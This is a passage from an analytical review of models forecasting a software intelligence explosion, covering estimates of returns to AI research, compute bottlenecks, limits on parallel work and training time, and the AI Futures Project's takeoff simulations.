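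The adjustment for hardware scale has better data behind it, but the data don't clearly support it. Larger machines may let researchers find improvements that nobody could have tested before, and these gains would disappear if hardware stopped growing. OpenAI's 16-month doubling time measures progress towards a fixed level of performance, which should leave out such gains. Epoch AI's nine-month figure may include them, so Davidson and Houlden multiply *r* by nine sixteenths. But Tadepalli reports a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months for the nine-month estimate, so the two figures may differ by chance. Without this adjustment, the chain of adjustments would give an *r* of about 2.1.

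Other evidence suggests that the adjustment should be much bigger. Tadepalli cites experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The experiments accounted for an almost 7,000-fold improvement in software between 2012 and 2023, but only 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If only that part counted, software would have improved by about 9% a year, far too slowly for progress to accelerate.

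Davidson agrees that this kind of dependence makes an explosion less likely. In his invented example, a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of a model for each word, makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones four times as efficient. A company that discovered the design and then made its training runs a thousand times larger would credit the algorithm with the fourfold gain, but training runs couldn't grow that much in a software intelligence explosion.

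Davidson still expects the real bias to be small, because companies probably compare their algorithms often. An innovation that is useful only at large scale would still help a company that already does large training runs. The 2.6-fold figure therefore probably understates what developers could achieve with the chips they have. Davidson asks AI companies to settle the question by training new algorithms with the previous year's amount of computing power and publishing the comparisons.

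Davidson and Houlden let *r* vary by a factor of three either way, from 0.4 to 3.6, distributed uniformly on a log scale. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, so their roughly 60% probability that progress accelerates after the initial jump follows directly from their choice of range.

### The parallel-work input and the limits of software

Davidson and Houlden multiply a λ of 0.6 by the 0.5 exponent on labour to get a median of 0.3 for *p*, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. The value of *p* matters less than the other inputs. With *r* at 2.4, each doubling takes 6% less time than the last if *p* is 0.15, and 22% less if *p* is 0.6.

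They have less evidence about how far software can improve, and start by comparing how efficiently AI and people learn. Lifetime learning may take a person about 10^24 operations. If the first AI to automate AI research fully took 10^28 operations to train, software could improve by four orders of magnitude just by matching a person's learning efficiency. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

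The human brain is probably far from the limit of learning efficiency. It has around 10^14 synapses but, at one piece of data per second, takes in only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. Scaling results for language models suggest that a system this large should learn from far more data, and a smaller one trained on more data might match the brain with tens of thousands of times less computing. AI could also study only relevant material, learn from better teaching, avoid the brain's slow connections, and share what it learns directly with other AI systems instead of putting it into words.

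Davidson and Houlden guess a range for each advantage and multiply the ranges together, which gives an estimated limit of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude beyond human learning. They lower the top figure to 10, partly because they may have counted some advantages twice. AI trails human learning by another 2 to 6 orders, so the total room for improvement is 6 to 16 orders. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress.

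These gains would be far larger than any observed so far. The largest cited improvement is a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model equivalent to GPT-2. The brain comparison also assumes that AI could exploit every advantage at once, even though its hardware has its own constraints.

The guess about the limit on progress has little effect on the early part of an explosion. In the median case, raising the limit from 6 years' worth of progress to 16 cuts the time needed for the first three years' worth only slightly, from about nine months to seven. The limit matters much more for whether progress can reach ten years' worth.

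### The results

Davidson and Houlden repeatedly drew all four inputs at random and recorded the fastest progress over any one-year or four-month period.

| Progress at the 2020–2024 pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers not to trust more than the first digit. They conclude more broadly that AI progress could easily average more than three times its earlier pace for a year and might exceed ten times. They don't expect thirty times without a radically new approach to AI.

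About three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and about three more separated the model behind ChatGPT from the reasoning model o3. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which is close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Three years of progress is therefore about three gaps of that size. In a software intelligence explosion, this progress would start from AI that could already do everything an AI company's researchers do.

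The time from full automation to superintelligence depends on how many years of ordinary progress separate the two. In the median case, three years of progress would take about seven months, and six years of progress would take a little over two years.

Training new models could slow progress, because frontier training runs last months. Eth and Davidson suggest using some efficiency gains to shorten runs. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant in which training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. This requires one extra doubling of software, but it barely changed the probabilities.

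Another version starts before full automation and has AI's contribution grow over five years. The chance of ten years' progress within one year rises to 32%, but Davidson and Houlden also gave this version a higher *r* and a more distant limit, because it starts when software is less advanced. So the increase is not evidence that gradual automation makes an explosion more dramatic.

The main simulation holds computing power constant, which is conservative because companies would probably keep buying chips. It also assumes, less cautiously, that nobody pauses for safety checks, for legal advice or to understand what the AI systems have done.

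### Better researchers and more researchers

In these models, a more capable AI counts as a larger number of AI researchers. The step that doubles *r* from 1.4 to 2.8 depends on this conversion of quality into quantity, so Tadepalli's objection that no number of beginners can replace an outstanding scientist applies to it. Such a conversion may be impossible for research that only the best people can do.

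Davidson and Houlden reply with a calculation that leaves out capability. They start again with an estimate of 1.4 for *r* and lower it to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency may cut the cost of running AI by only a factor of two to four. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods that reduce running costs directly, such as training a small model to imitate a large one or storing numbers with less precision. They conclude that *r* is still fairly likely to exceed 1.

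This reply is weaker than it looks because the second calculation leaves out the later cuts for fixed hardware and falling returns, which took the main estimate from 4 down to 1.2. Similar cuts would put most of the second calculation's range below 1. Copies of the same AI that need less compute might then not be enough to keep progress accelerating.

Tadepalli's own model also lets quantity substitute for quality, but only within a single task, where he finds the assumption more reasonable. He acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research taste than any human. If quantity can't replace quality, a small improvement in research taste might be worth more than a huge number of extra AI copies, and the usual models would underestimate its value.

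Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden think it would probably last at least several. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explosion. In the median case, *r* falls below 1 after less than two orders of magnitude, so the acceleration does not last much longer than Erdil and Barnett expect. Davidson and Houlden expect large gains afterwards because progress would still be several times as fast as it used to be, even while slowing down.

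The size of the initial jump is therefore central to the dispute. If it were only twofold and progress soon slowed, the result would be little more than a good year or two for AI research. An eightfold jump would bring more than four years of progress in the first year, even if acceleration soon ended.

### Newer measurements

Since Davidson and Houlden published their estimates in August 2025, others have produced evidence on several of their inputs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that efficiency grows sixfold a year, which means it doubles every 4.6 months rather than the six months Davidson and Houlden used. Faster doubling does not by itself shorten the time needed to make three years' worth of progress, because each year's worth then contains more doublings.

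A sixfold yearly gain does affect *r*. Dividing it by Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff gives about 2.1. The gain comes from the benchmark scores of finished models, so it already includes improvements after pretraining. The 2.1 can therefore replace both the starting estimate of 1.4 and its multiplication by 1.45, which together gave 2.0. With the other adjustments unchanged, *r* again comes to about 1.2. The newer data support this part of the calculation but provide no evidence on the doubling for capability or the cuts for fixed hardware.

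Software may also account for more than half of AI progress. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a similar view from McCandlish, who expects AI's growing role in research to speed up progress even without much larger training runs. If software's share were three quarters, three years of total progress would equal four years of software progress. With software progress eight times faster, that would take six months, rather than the nine months it would take if software's share were half, before counting any further acceleration.

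The evidence for such a high share comes mainly from one company. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure of fewer than 10^26 operations includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that the figure covers only "most" of the year's models, so the largest may have used more. Smaller training runs also don't mean the company used less computing power for research, because experiments use it too.

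Davidson and Houlden measure their eightfold jump against the pace of 2020 to 2024, and AI companies are already progressing faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as in a comparison period that begins around then, so the two increases may be separate. If they are, multiplying them puts Anthropic's current pace at more than three times that of the early 2020s. This is only a rough guide, because the index tracks the best models from every company, while METR studied well-specified tasks at one. If it is roughly right, an eightfold pace at full automation would be only two or three times as fast as Anthropic's progress today.

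## Limits from experiments and from working in parallel

In their median case, Davidson and Houlden expect a 900-fold increase in research labour to make software progress only eight times as fast. Even that may be too optimistic, because AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a huge workforce needs enough separate, useful jobs to do at once. Some steps also take time however many researchers there are, because nobody can learn from a training run until it has produced results.

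### Labour and computing power as substitutes

A team that is short of chips can partly make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well this works, just as it measures how well one research task makes up for another. If *K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is labour and γ is the weight on computing, research effort is

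$$R = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes *K* to the power γ times *L* to the power 1 − γ. The table shows how many times research effort multiplies when labour grows and computing stays fixed, with γ at a half:

| σ | Twice the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
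| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 30 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | About 300 | No limit |

If σ is 1, 900 times as much labour produces 30 times the research effort. If σ is 0.1, the same increase in labour produces only 8% more effort, because nearly all the extra researchers would be waiting for chips. A penalty for working in parallel would further reduce the effect on the pace of progress.

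Any σ below 1 caps research effort, but the cap can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case where σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then speed up software progress about thirtyfold, nearly four times the jump in Davidson and Houlden's median case.

Doubling the labour has almost the same effect whether σ is 0.83, 1 or 2.58. It is therefore hard to predict the effect of a 900-fold increase from ordinary changes in staffing.

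Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, once AI can replace human researchers:

- If σ is above 1, the shortage of chips doesn't affect the condition, and progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1.
- If σ equals 1, progress accelerates if (1 − γ)λ/β is above 1, which is harder to achieve.
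- If σ is below 1, research effort hits its ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed number of human researchers set off an explosion without help from AI. So if σ is below 1, the need for experiments caps the speed of research, which can jump to that cap but can't keep accelerating. If σ is above 1, the need for experiments can only delay takeoff.

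### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research between people and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. A company that can easily replace people with computing should respond by using far more computing per employee, while one that can't should keep roughly the same mix.

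Their data set has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured the percentage by which computing per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. That percentage equals σ if companies minimise their costs. They found a value of 2.58, which makes labour and computing good substitutes.

The second version of their model uses the number of experiments instead of raw computing. It assumes that researchers learn most from experiments close to the size of the largest models, so it divides research computing by the computing used to train those models. These experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper, because the models grew so quickly, but companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing rather than wages. When buyers spend a larger share on something whose price is rising, they usually have no good replacement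 for it. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The same spending records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a small experiment is as good as a large one. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version. But adding training compute to the calculation removed the whole effect, and it should not have changed σ if that version were correct.

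Both versions also depend on a rough guess about how much computing power companies use for research, which they rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu assume it is a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction stayed constant, getting its value wrong would not distort the estimates, but a large change over time could distort both. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because a constant fraction implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes.

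Even the fraction for 2024 is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments rather than final training runs. The paper describes Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive.

### The middle case can still stop an explosion

Davidson and Houlden set σ at 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. This avoids a ceiling, but acceleration still depends heavily on the weight given to computing. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should match its weight in production, so they set γ, the weight of computing, at two thirds.

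More labour would then contribute only a third as much as more labour and computing together. Dividing *r* by three puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. Their estimate for language models, for example, falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller reduction, from 4 to 3, to account for computing not growing. They argue that growth in computing hasn't increased the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because the frontier models have grown too. Stopping that growth would therefore matter less than it seems. Improvements after pretraining also depend less on large experiments.

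If Ho and Whitfill's cut replaced Davidson and Houlden's, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, *r* would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow from the start. The initial jump would also shrink. With an exponent on labour of one third instead of a half, Davidson and Houlden's formula turns the 900-fold increase into a sixfold speed-up instead of a fifteenfold one.

AI researchers' guesses suggest that computing matters less than Ho and Whitfill assume. Davidson and Houlden report that researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, thought their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the computing. With γ at two thirds and λ at 0.6, the slowdown would be about 60%. But the researchers were guessing about a situation they hadn't experienced. Computing came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating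 AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but some participants saw it as an engineering problem and others as a physical barrier.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of chips. Researchers could run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, any researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.

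Both replies have limits in Whitfill and Wu's second model. If a company can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand times as many. But this fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion unless AI keeps getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. Greater efficiency doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because it improves the frontier model and the experiment equally. Efficiency helps only if experiments can stay small while the best models improve.

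A key question in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* is whether the important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help large training runs most.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which improving an algorithm helps only until its quality matches the available training compute. If a company has 100 units of training compute, raising the quality of its algorithms from 50 to 100 would double the AI's capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 would do nothing until the company bought more chips. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they were planning larger runs,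 in which case researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different algorithms.

Better researchers could also waste less computing. Eth and Davidson expect them to catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop each one once the result is clear. *ComputeWise* (2026) measured how much computing current AI agents waste on nine research tasks, using a simulated chip that replays recorded results. Over 148 runs, 52% of the chip time went to necessary work and 22% to unnecessary work, and the chip was idle for the other 26%. Eliminating all the waste would almost double the useful work. But that gain can happen only once, and it may be larger than usual because *ComputeWise* kept tasks on which the waste persisted.

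Extra computing power is also of limited use to agents that run out of good ideas. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents' results typically stopped improving after about nine hours, and the agents used much of the later computing for retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments.

Choosing better experiments could bring more lasting gains. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts make these choices. It expresses their skill as a compute multiplier, roughly how much further the same computing goes with better choices. It estimates that the multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, that takes about four months. If this trend continued and applied to real research, better judgement could make up for a large shortage of chips. However, the tasks ran on a single chip and gave fast, clear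 scores, while frontier research involves much larger experiments with slower feedback.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should now run experiments. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each improves an algorithm. Another is to test how often an improvement found in small training runs still works in large ones. They also want to know how much software progress comes from better data, because they would consider an explosion less likely if data accounted for most of it.

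Patel and Han compared data with model design, and Gundlach and colleagues tested scale dependence. Their results partly answer these questions, but neither team varied how much labour and computing researchers had, so the results don't measure σ. Ho and Whitfill also warn that a proper test at the frontier would need enough computing for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a randomised trial of this kind among the evidence they wanted from AI companies. Because giving teams random numbers of staff and chips would be expensive, they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. The answers could show whether σ is close to zero, but would hardly distinguish 0.83 from 1, because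 the expected result of a doubling is almost the same for both values.

Cunningham and colleagues also try to avoid the problem by asking how much research effort rises as AI improves, whatever the bottlenecks. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the capabilities index raised research effort by 15%. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to about 9% per point since early 2025. That is probably an overestimate, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing.

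### A ceiling on useful parallel work

Even with unlimited chips, a company might run out of ways to use more researchers at once. The growth law accounts for duplicated work through λ, but every doubling of research effort still speeds up progress by the same factor. Under this law, with λ at 0.6, a trillion times as much effort would complete a year's progress in about two seconds.

Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install and test them, and then repeat the process several times. Building a second factory doubles the output of robots, but adding a second research team achieves almost nothing if it designs the same improvement as the first.

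He therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology to the growth model. It covers everything that helps people or AI systems divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is software that lets a team of AI agents work on one project. At any moment, the useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology.

The outcome then depends on how quickly that technology improves. Eth and Davidson's toy company shows the difference. In the version that accelerates, each doubling of software takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, while the number of AI researchers doubles. The table adds a limit on how many of them can do useful work at once:

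| Growth in useful researchers per software doubling | Time for the first three doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | The explosion is unchanged and reaches its mathematical limit in 8 months |
| 1.75 times | 2, 1.7 and 1.5 months | The explosion is slower and takes 14 months |
| 1.5 times | 2, 2 and 2 months | Progress is steady and never accelerates |

These match Trammell's three cases. If parallelization technology keeps up with the supply of researchers, the difficulty of working in parallel makes no difference. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology being developed, the explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automation can speed up progress but can't make it keep accelerating.

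The historical estimates of *r* can therefore rule out an explosion but cannot show that one would happen. Even if software has improved faster than research effort, the outcome depends on a rate of improvement that Trammell says researchers have barely studied. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so the historical record contains little evidence about what happens when researchers are plentiful.

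AI systems doing research could work in parallel more easily than people in some ways, because new copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many can work together. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, he suggests that a company could also build larger minds instead of adding more separate ones, which would leave less work to coordinate. But copies of today's models tend to share blind spots. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

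Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The fixed time would help distinguish losses due to working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit on parallel work rises.

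### Waiting for training runs

Extra researchers can't remove the time it takes to train a model. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each experiment includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. If software doubled every 11 days, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, a model that took three months to train would finish with algorithms about eight doublings out of date.

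In Davidson and Houlden's retraining variant, each doubling of the pace of progress requires one extra doubling of software to shorten training. In a typical accelerating case, the pace therefore doubles after about six doublings of software instead of five. After 30 doublings of software, progress is 32 times as fast as at the start, rather than 64 times.

This hardly affects their results:

| Progress at the 2020–2024 pace | Without retraining | With retraining |
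|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 14% |

Some of the probabilities are even slightly higher with retraining. One reason is that training runs can lengthen again when progress slows, which makes the slowdown gentler. But the differences are close to the one-point variation across Davidson and Houlden's own runs of the main model.

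The test is less demanding than it looks. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the initial jump already includes training time, so the variant changes only what happens after the jump. If training makes the jump smaller than they think, this comparison can't show it. The variant also lets training runs keep getting shorter, with no minimum length.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on the generation time, which is how long it takes for one improvement to help produce the next. He proves that capability can grow without bound by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, so a minimum generation time would rule out the most extreme forms of explosion. He thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time could shrink that quickly.

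Progress can still accelerate dramatically with a fixed generation time, which limits how often improvements can build on one another but not how large each improvement can be. Suppose each generation takes three months and successive generations multiply the quality of software by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Software then improves about 33,000-fold in a year, and during the last generation it doubles every 11 days.

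*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reaches a similar result by adding a fixed delay between finding an idea and using it to improve the research workforce. Software then never becomes infinitely good in a finite time, whatever the value of *r*. If *r* is above 1, growth still eventually becomes faster than exponential. With *r* at 1.2 and a three-month delay, the number of orders of magnitude of total improvement would eventually roughly double every year. The proof doesn't cover improvements that take effect immediately. Eth and Davidson expect some progress to come from better prompts and changes to the tools around a model, which could avoid much of the delay.

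Serial time therefore delays takeoff and rules out infinite speed, but it doesn't by itself prevent acceleration. It can also set a minimum duration. If superintelligence were six generations beyond full automation and each generation had to take at least a month, getting there would take at least six months, however many AI researchers a company had.

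## Models that separate coding from research judgement

When chips and training time are the bottleneck, a laboratory gains more from choosing better experiments than from writing code faster. The AI Futures Project therefore models coding separately from research taste. Coding covers building and running experiments, while research taste covers choosing them and learning from the results. The group measures takeoff as the time between named milestones, each defined by what an AI can do.

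### The AI 2027 forecast

The group's early method appears in Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which supplied the timetable for the scenario *AI 2027*. They held training compute fixed and guessed how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next. They then divided that time by how many times faster AI would make software research.

| Milestone | Time people alone would need to reach the next one (80% interval) | AI speed-up | Median calendar time to the next one |
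|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years (1.5–10), with a separate 15% chance of no time at all | 5 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | – | 2,000 | – |

A company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all research work. The gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best human researcher and the company's median researcher. Superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

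The speed-up grows during each step, because AI keeps improving on the way to the next milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland let it grow exponentially from its starting value *s*₀ to its final value *s*₁. If people alone would need *H* years, the step takes

$$\text{duration} = H \times \frac{1/s_0 - 1/s_1}{\ln(s_1/s_0)}$$

For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, *H* is 4 years and the speed-up rises from 5 to 25. The step takes 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) ÷ 1.61, or 0.4 years, the same as if AI had made research ten times as fast throughout. The 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher lowers the median to 0.3 years.

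The three medians add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is about a year because the distributions have long upper tails. If a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the median arrival date for superintelligence would be April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

### Where the numbers came from

For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what a superhuman coder might lack. If it needed only new training exercises, people might take two years to supply them. If the training also needed much more computing power, or if the missing skill required a scientific advance, they guessed it would take about five years.

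They calculated the next step, to a superintelligent researcher, by assuming that ideas get harder to find. They supposed that people would have done ten years' worth of research by the time AI matched a median researcher at the company, and that AI would match the best one after five more years' worth. That jump would multiply total research by 1.5. A superintelligent researcher is two more jumps of that size away, so the total must grow by another factor of 1.5², from 15 years to almost 34, which takes 19 years. If the first jump took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years, about three times as long.

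The speed-up estimates also depend heavily on judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected coding to become about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They estimated the gain from superhuman researchers in three ways. Multiplying the individual benefits together gave a factor of 417, which they thought too high. Two calculations based on surveys gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25.

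One of these calculations starts with everyone at the company working 30 times as fast. Each person would then have a thirtieth as much computing power per unit of working time, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought would cut the gain to sevenfold. They multiplied this by 3 for having thirty times as many workers and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the standard of the best researcher. They then roughly halved the total because copies of one AI would share its blind spots.

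The surveys behind these numbers were small. Kokotajlo and Lifland based their guess about computing on a poll of six AI safety researchers, who typically expected to be 40% slower with a tenth of the computing. They assumed a 60% slowdown because frontier research uses more computing. To estimate the value of talent, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best researcher would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by median researchers. Better research taste alone would account for a factor of 3.25.

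The increase from a 25-fold to a 250-fold speed-up comes from squaring that 3.25, since a superintelligent researcher is two jumps of that size above the best human. This extrapolates from eight people's answers about their colleagues to abilities that nobody has. Kokotajlo and Lifland saw no sign that returns to talent were levelling off among the best researchers, and thought that AI taste could eventually be worth a factor of 1,000 or more.

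In these models, research taste also addresses the objection from Amdahl's law that tasks AI cannot speed up will limit overall progress. If AI chose experiments that were three times as valuable, research would progress three times as fast even if each experiment took as long to run as before. Such tasks would still slow each experiment, but they would not put a fixed ceiling on progress.

They also thought Davidson's way of converting capability into extra workers undervalued better thinking. They argued that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would never play as well as the best chess programs, however long he studied.

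Professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch expected a slower start. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years for the first step, and three gave one year for the second, compared with 0.3 years for each in the published forecast.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, a simulation that calculates the speed-ups instead of assuming them. It also lets a company's computing power grow during takeoff. In the model, AI's coding ability and research taste depend on effective compute, which combines training compute and software efficiency.

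The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. Using 5% of the company's computing, this AI must by itself be as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI. This standard is lower than the one for a superhuman coder, so takeoff measured from the Automated Coder starts earlier.

The modellers originally estimated the effective compute needed for the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. As effective compute rises towards that level, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks, following an S-shaped curve. People move to the remaining tasks, and coding tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is a third). The model also applies a steep penalty to parallel work, so doubling coding labour multiplies its effective contribution by only about 1.4.

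Coding labour and computing combine to produce experiments. The median elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is about 0.87, which is close enough to 1 that the ceiling on progress is high but very uncertain. Lifland's 90% interval for the effect of unlimited coding labour runs from a twofold to a 200-fold speed-up.

During the second stage, AI acquires the research taste of the best human researcher, and people become unnecessary for AI research. This stage is short if the Automated Coder already has good taste, if its coding greatly accelerates research, or if taste improves quickly. The model uses the average taste of everyone doing the research, with AI replacing the researchers it has surpassed. AI makes little difference at first, when it replaces only those with the weakest taste, and more once it surpasses most of them.

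In the simulation, a top researcher has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, and each further step of the same size multiplies taste by 3.7 again. An AI three steps above the median would make choices about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's, but that figure is a guess about minds far outside the human range. Using average taste may also understate the influence of the few people who set a laboratory's direction.

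In the third stage, AI improves its own software without human researchers. The growth law has the same form as before, but research effort is now taste, *T*, multiplied by the output of experiments, *X*:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto \frac{T \times X}{A^{\beta}}$$

### When better taste is enough by itself

To find out whether taste alone could sustain an explosion, hold coding and computing fixed. *X* then stays constant, and only better software can raise effective compute. If taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of effective compute, it grows in proportion to *A* to the power *m*, and the growth rate of software is proportional to

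$$A^{m-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if *m* is greater than β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity. The ratio *m*/β has the same role as *r* in Davidson and Houlden's model, but the gain comes from better choices instead of more AI workers. Each doubling of taste takes

$$2^{\frac{\beta}{m}-1}$$

times as long as the last.

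With Lifland's median inputs, *m* is 0.248 and β is 0.315. The ratio *m*/β is therefore 0.79, which is below the threshold of 1, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. But his inputs are uncertain, and the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they do so at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* forecast, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

Most of that change from *AI 2027* comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The modellers based the new estimate on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Whether research taste will follow the same pattern is one of the least certain parts of the model.

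Simulations below the threshold can still reach superintelligence, because the company keeps adding computing power and its AI keeps getting better at coding. But in some of them, the software explosion dies down and further progress requires more chips.

### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

The December results for Lifland's inputs were slower than his own forecast:

| Automated Coder to superintelligence | Simulation | Lifland's overall judgement |
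|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | About 5 years | About 2 years |

The percentages come from the original announcement. The medians come from a summary a reader wrote after talking with the modellers. That summary also gives Kokotajlo's overall median as 18 months, a figure that later papers have adopted. Kokotajlo said he had quickly eyeballed his own distribution.

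Lifland expected a faster takeoff than the simulation produced, mainly because it leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He thought these effects would often bring superintelligence within three years, even when better taste could not sustain an explosion. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to move into research that needs less computing. Unknown errors in the simulation might mean a slower takeoff, but he judged the reasons to expect a faster one to be stronger.

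Kokotajlo also moved probability from the slow end of his distribution to the fast end. In the simulations, takeoffs that start sooner tend to be faster, partly because the same inputs speed up progress before and after the Automated Coder. He was not sure this was right, because if the Automated Coder took many years to arrive, companies would by then have accumulated huge amounts of computing power, which might make the takeoff extremely fast.

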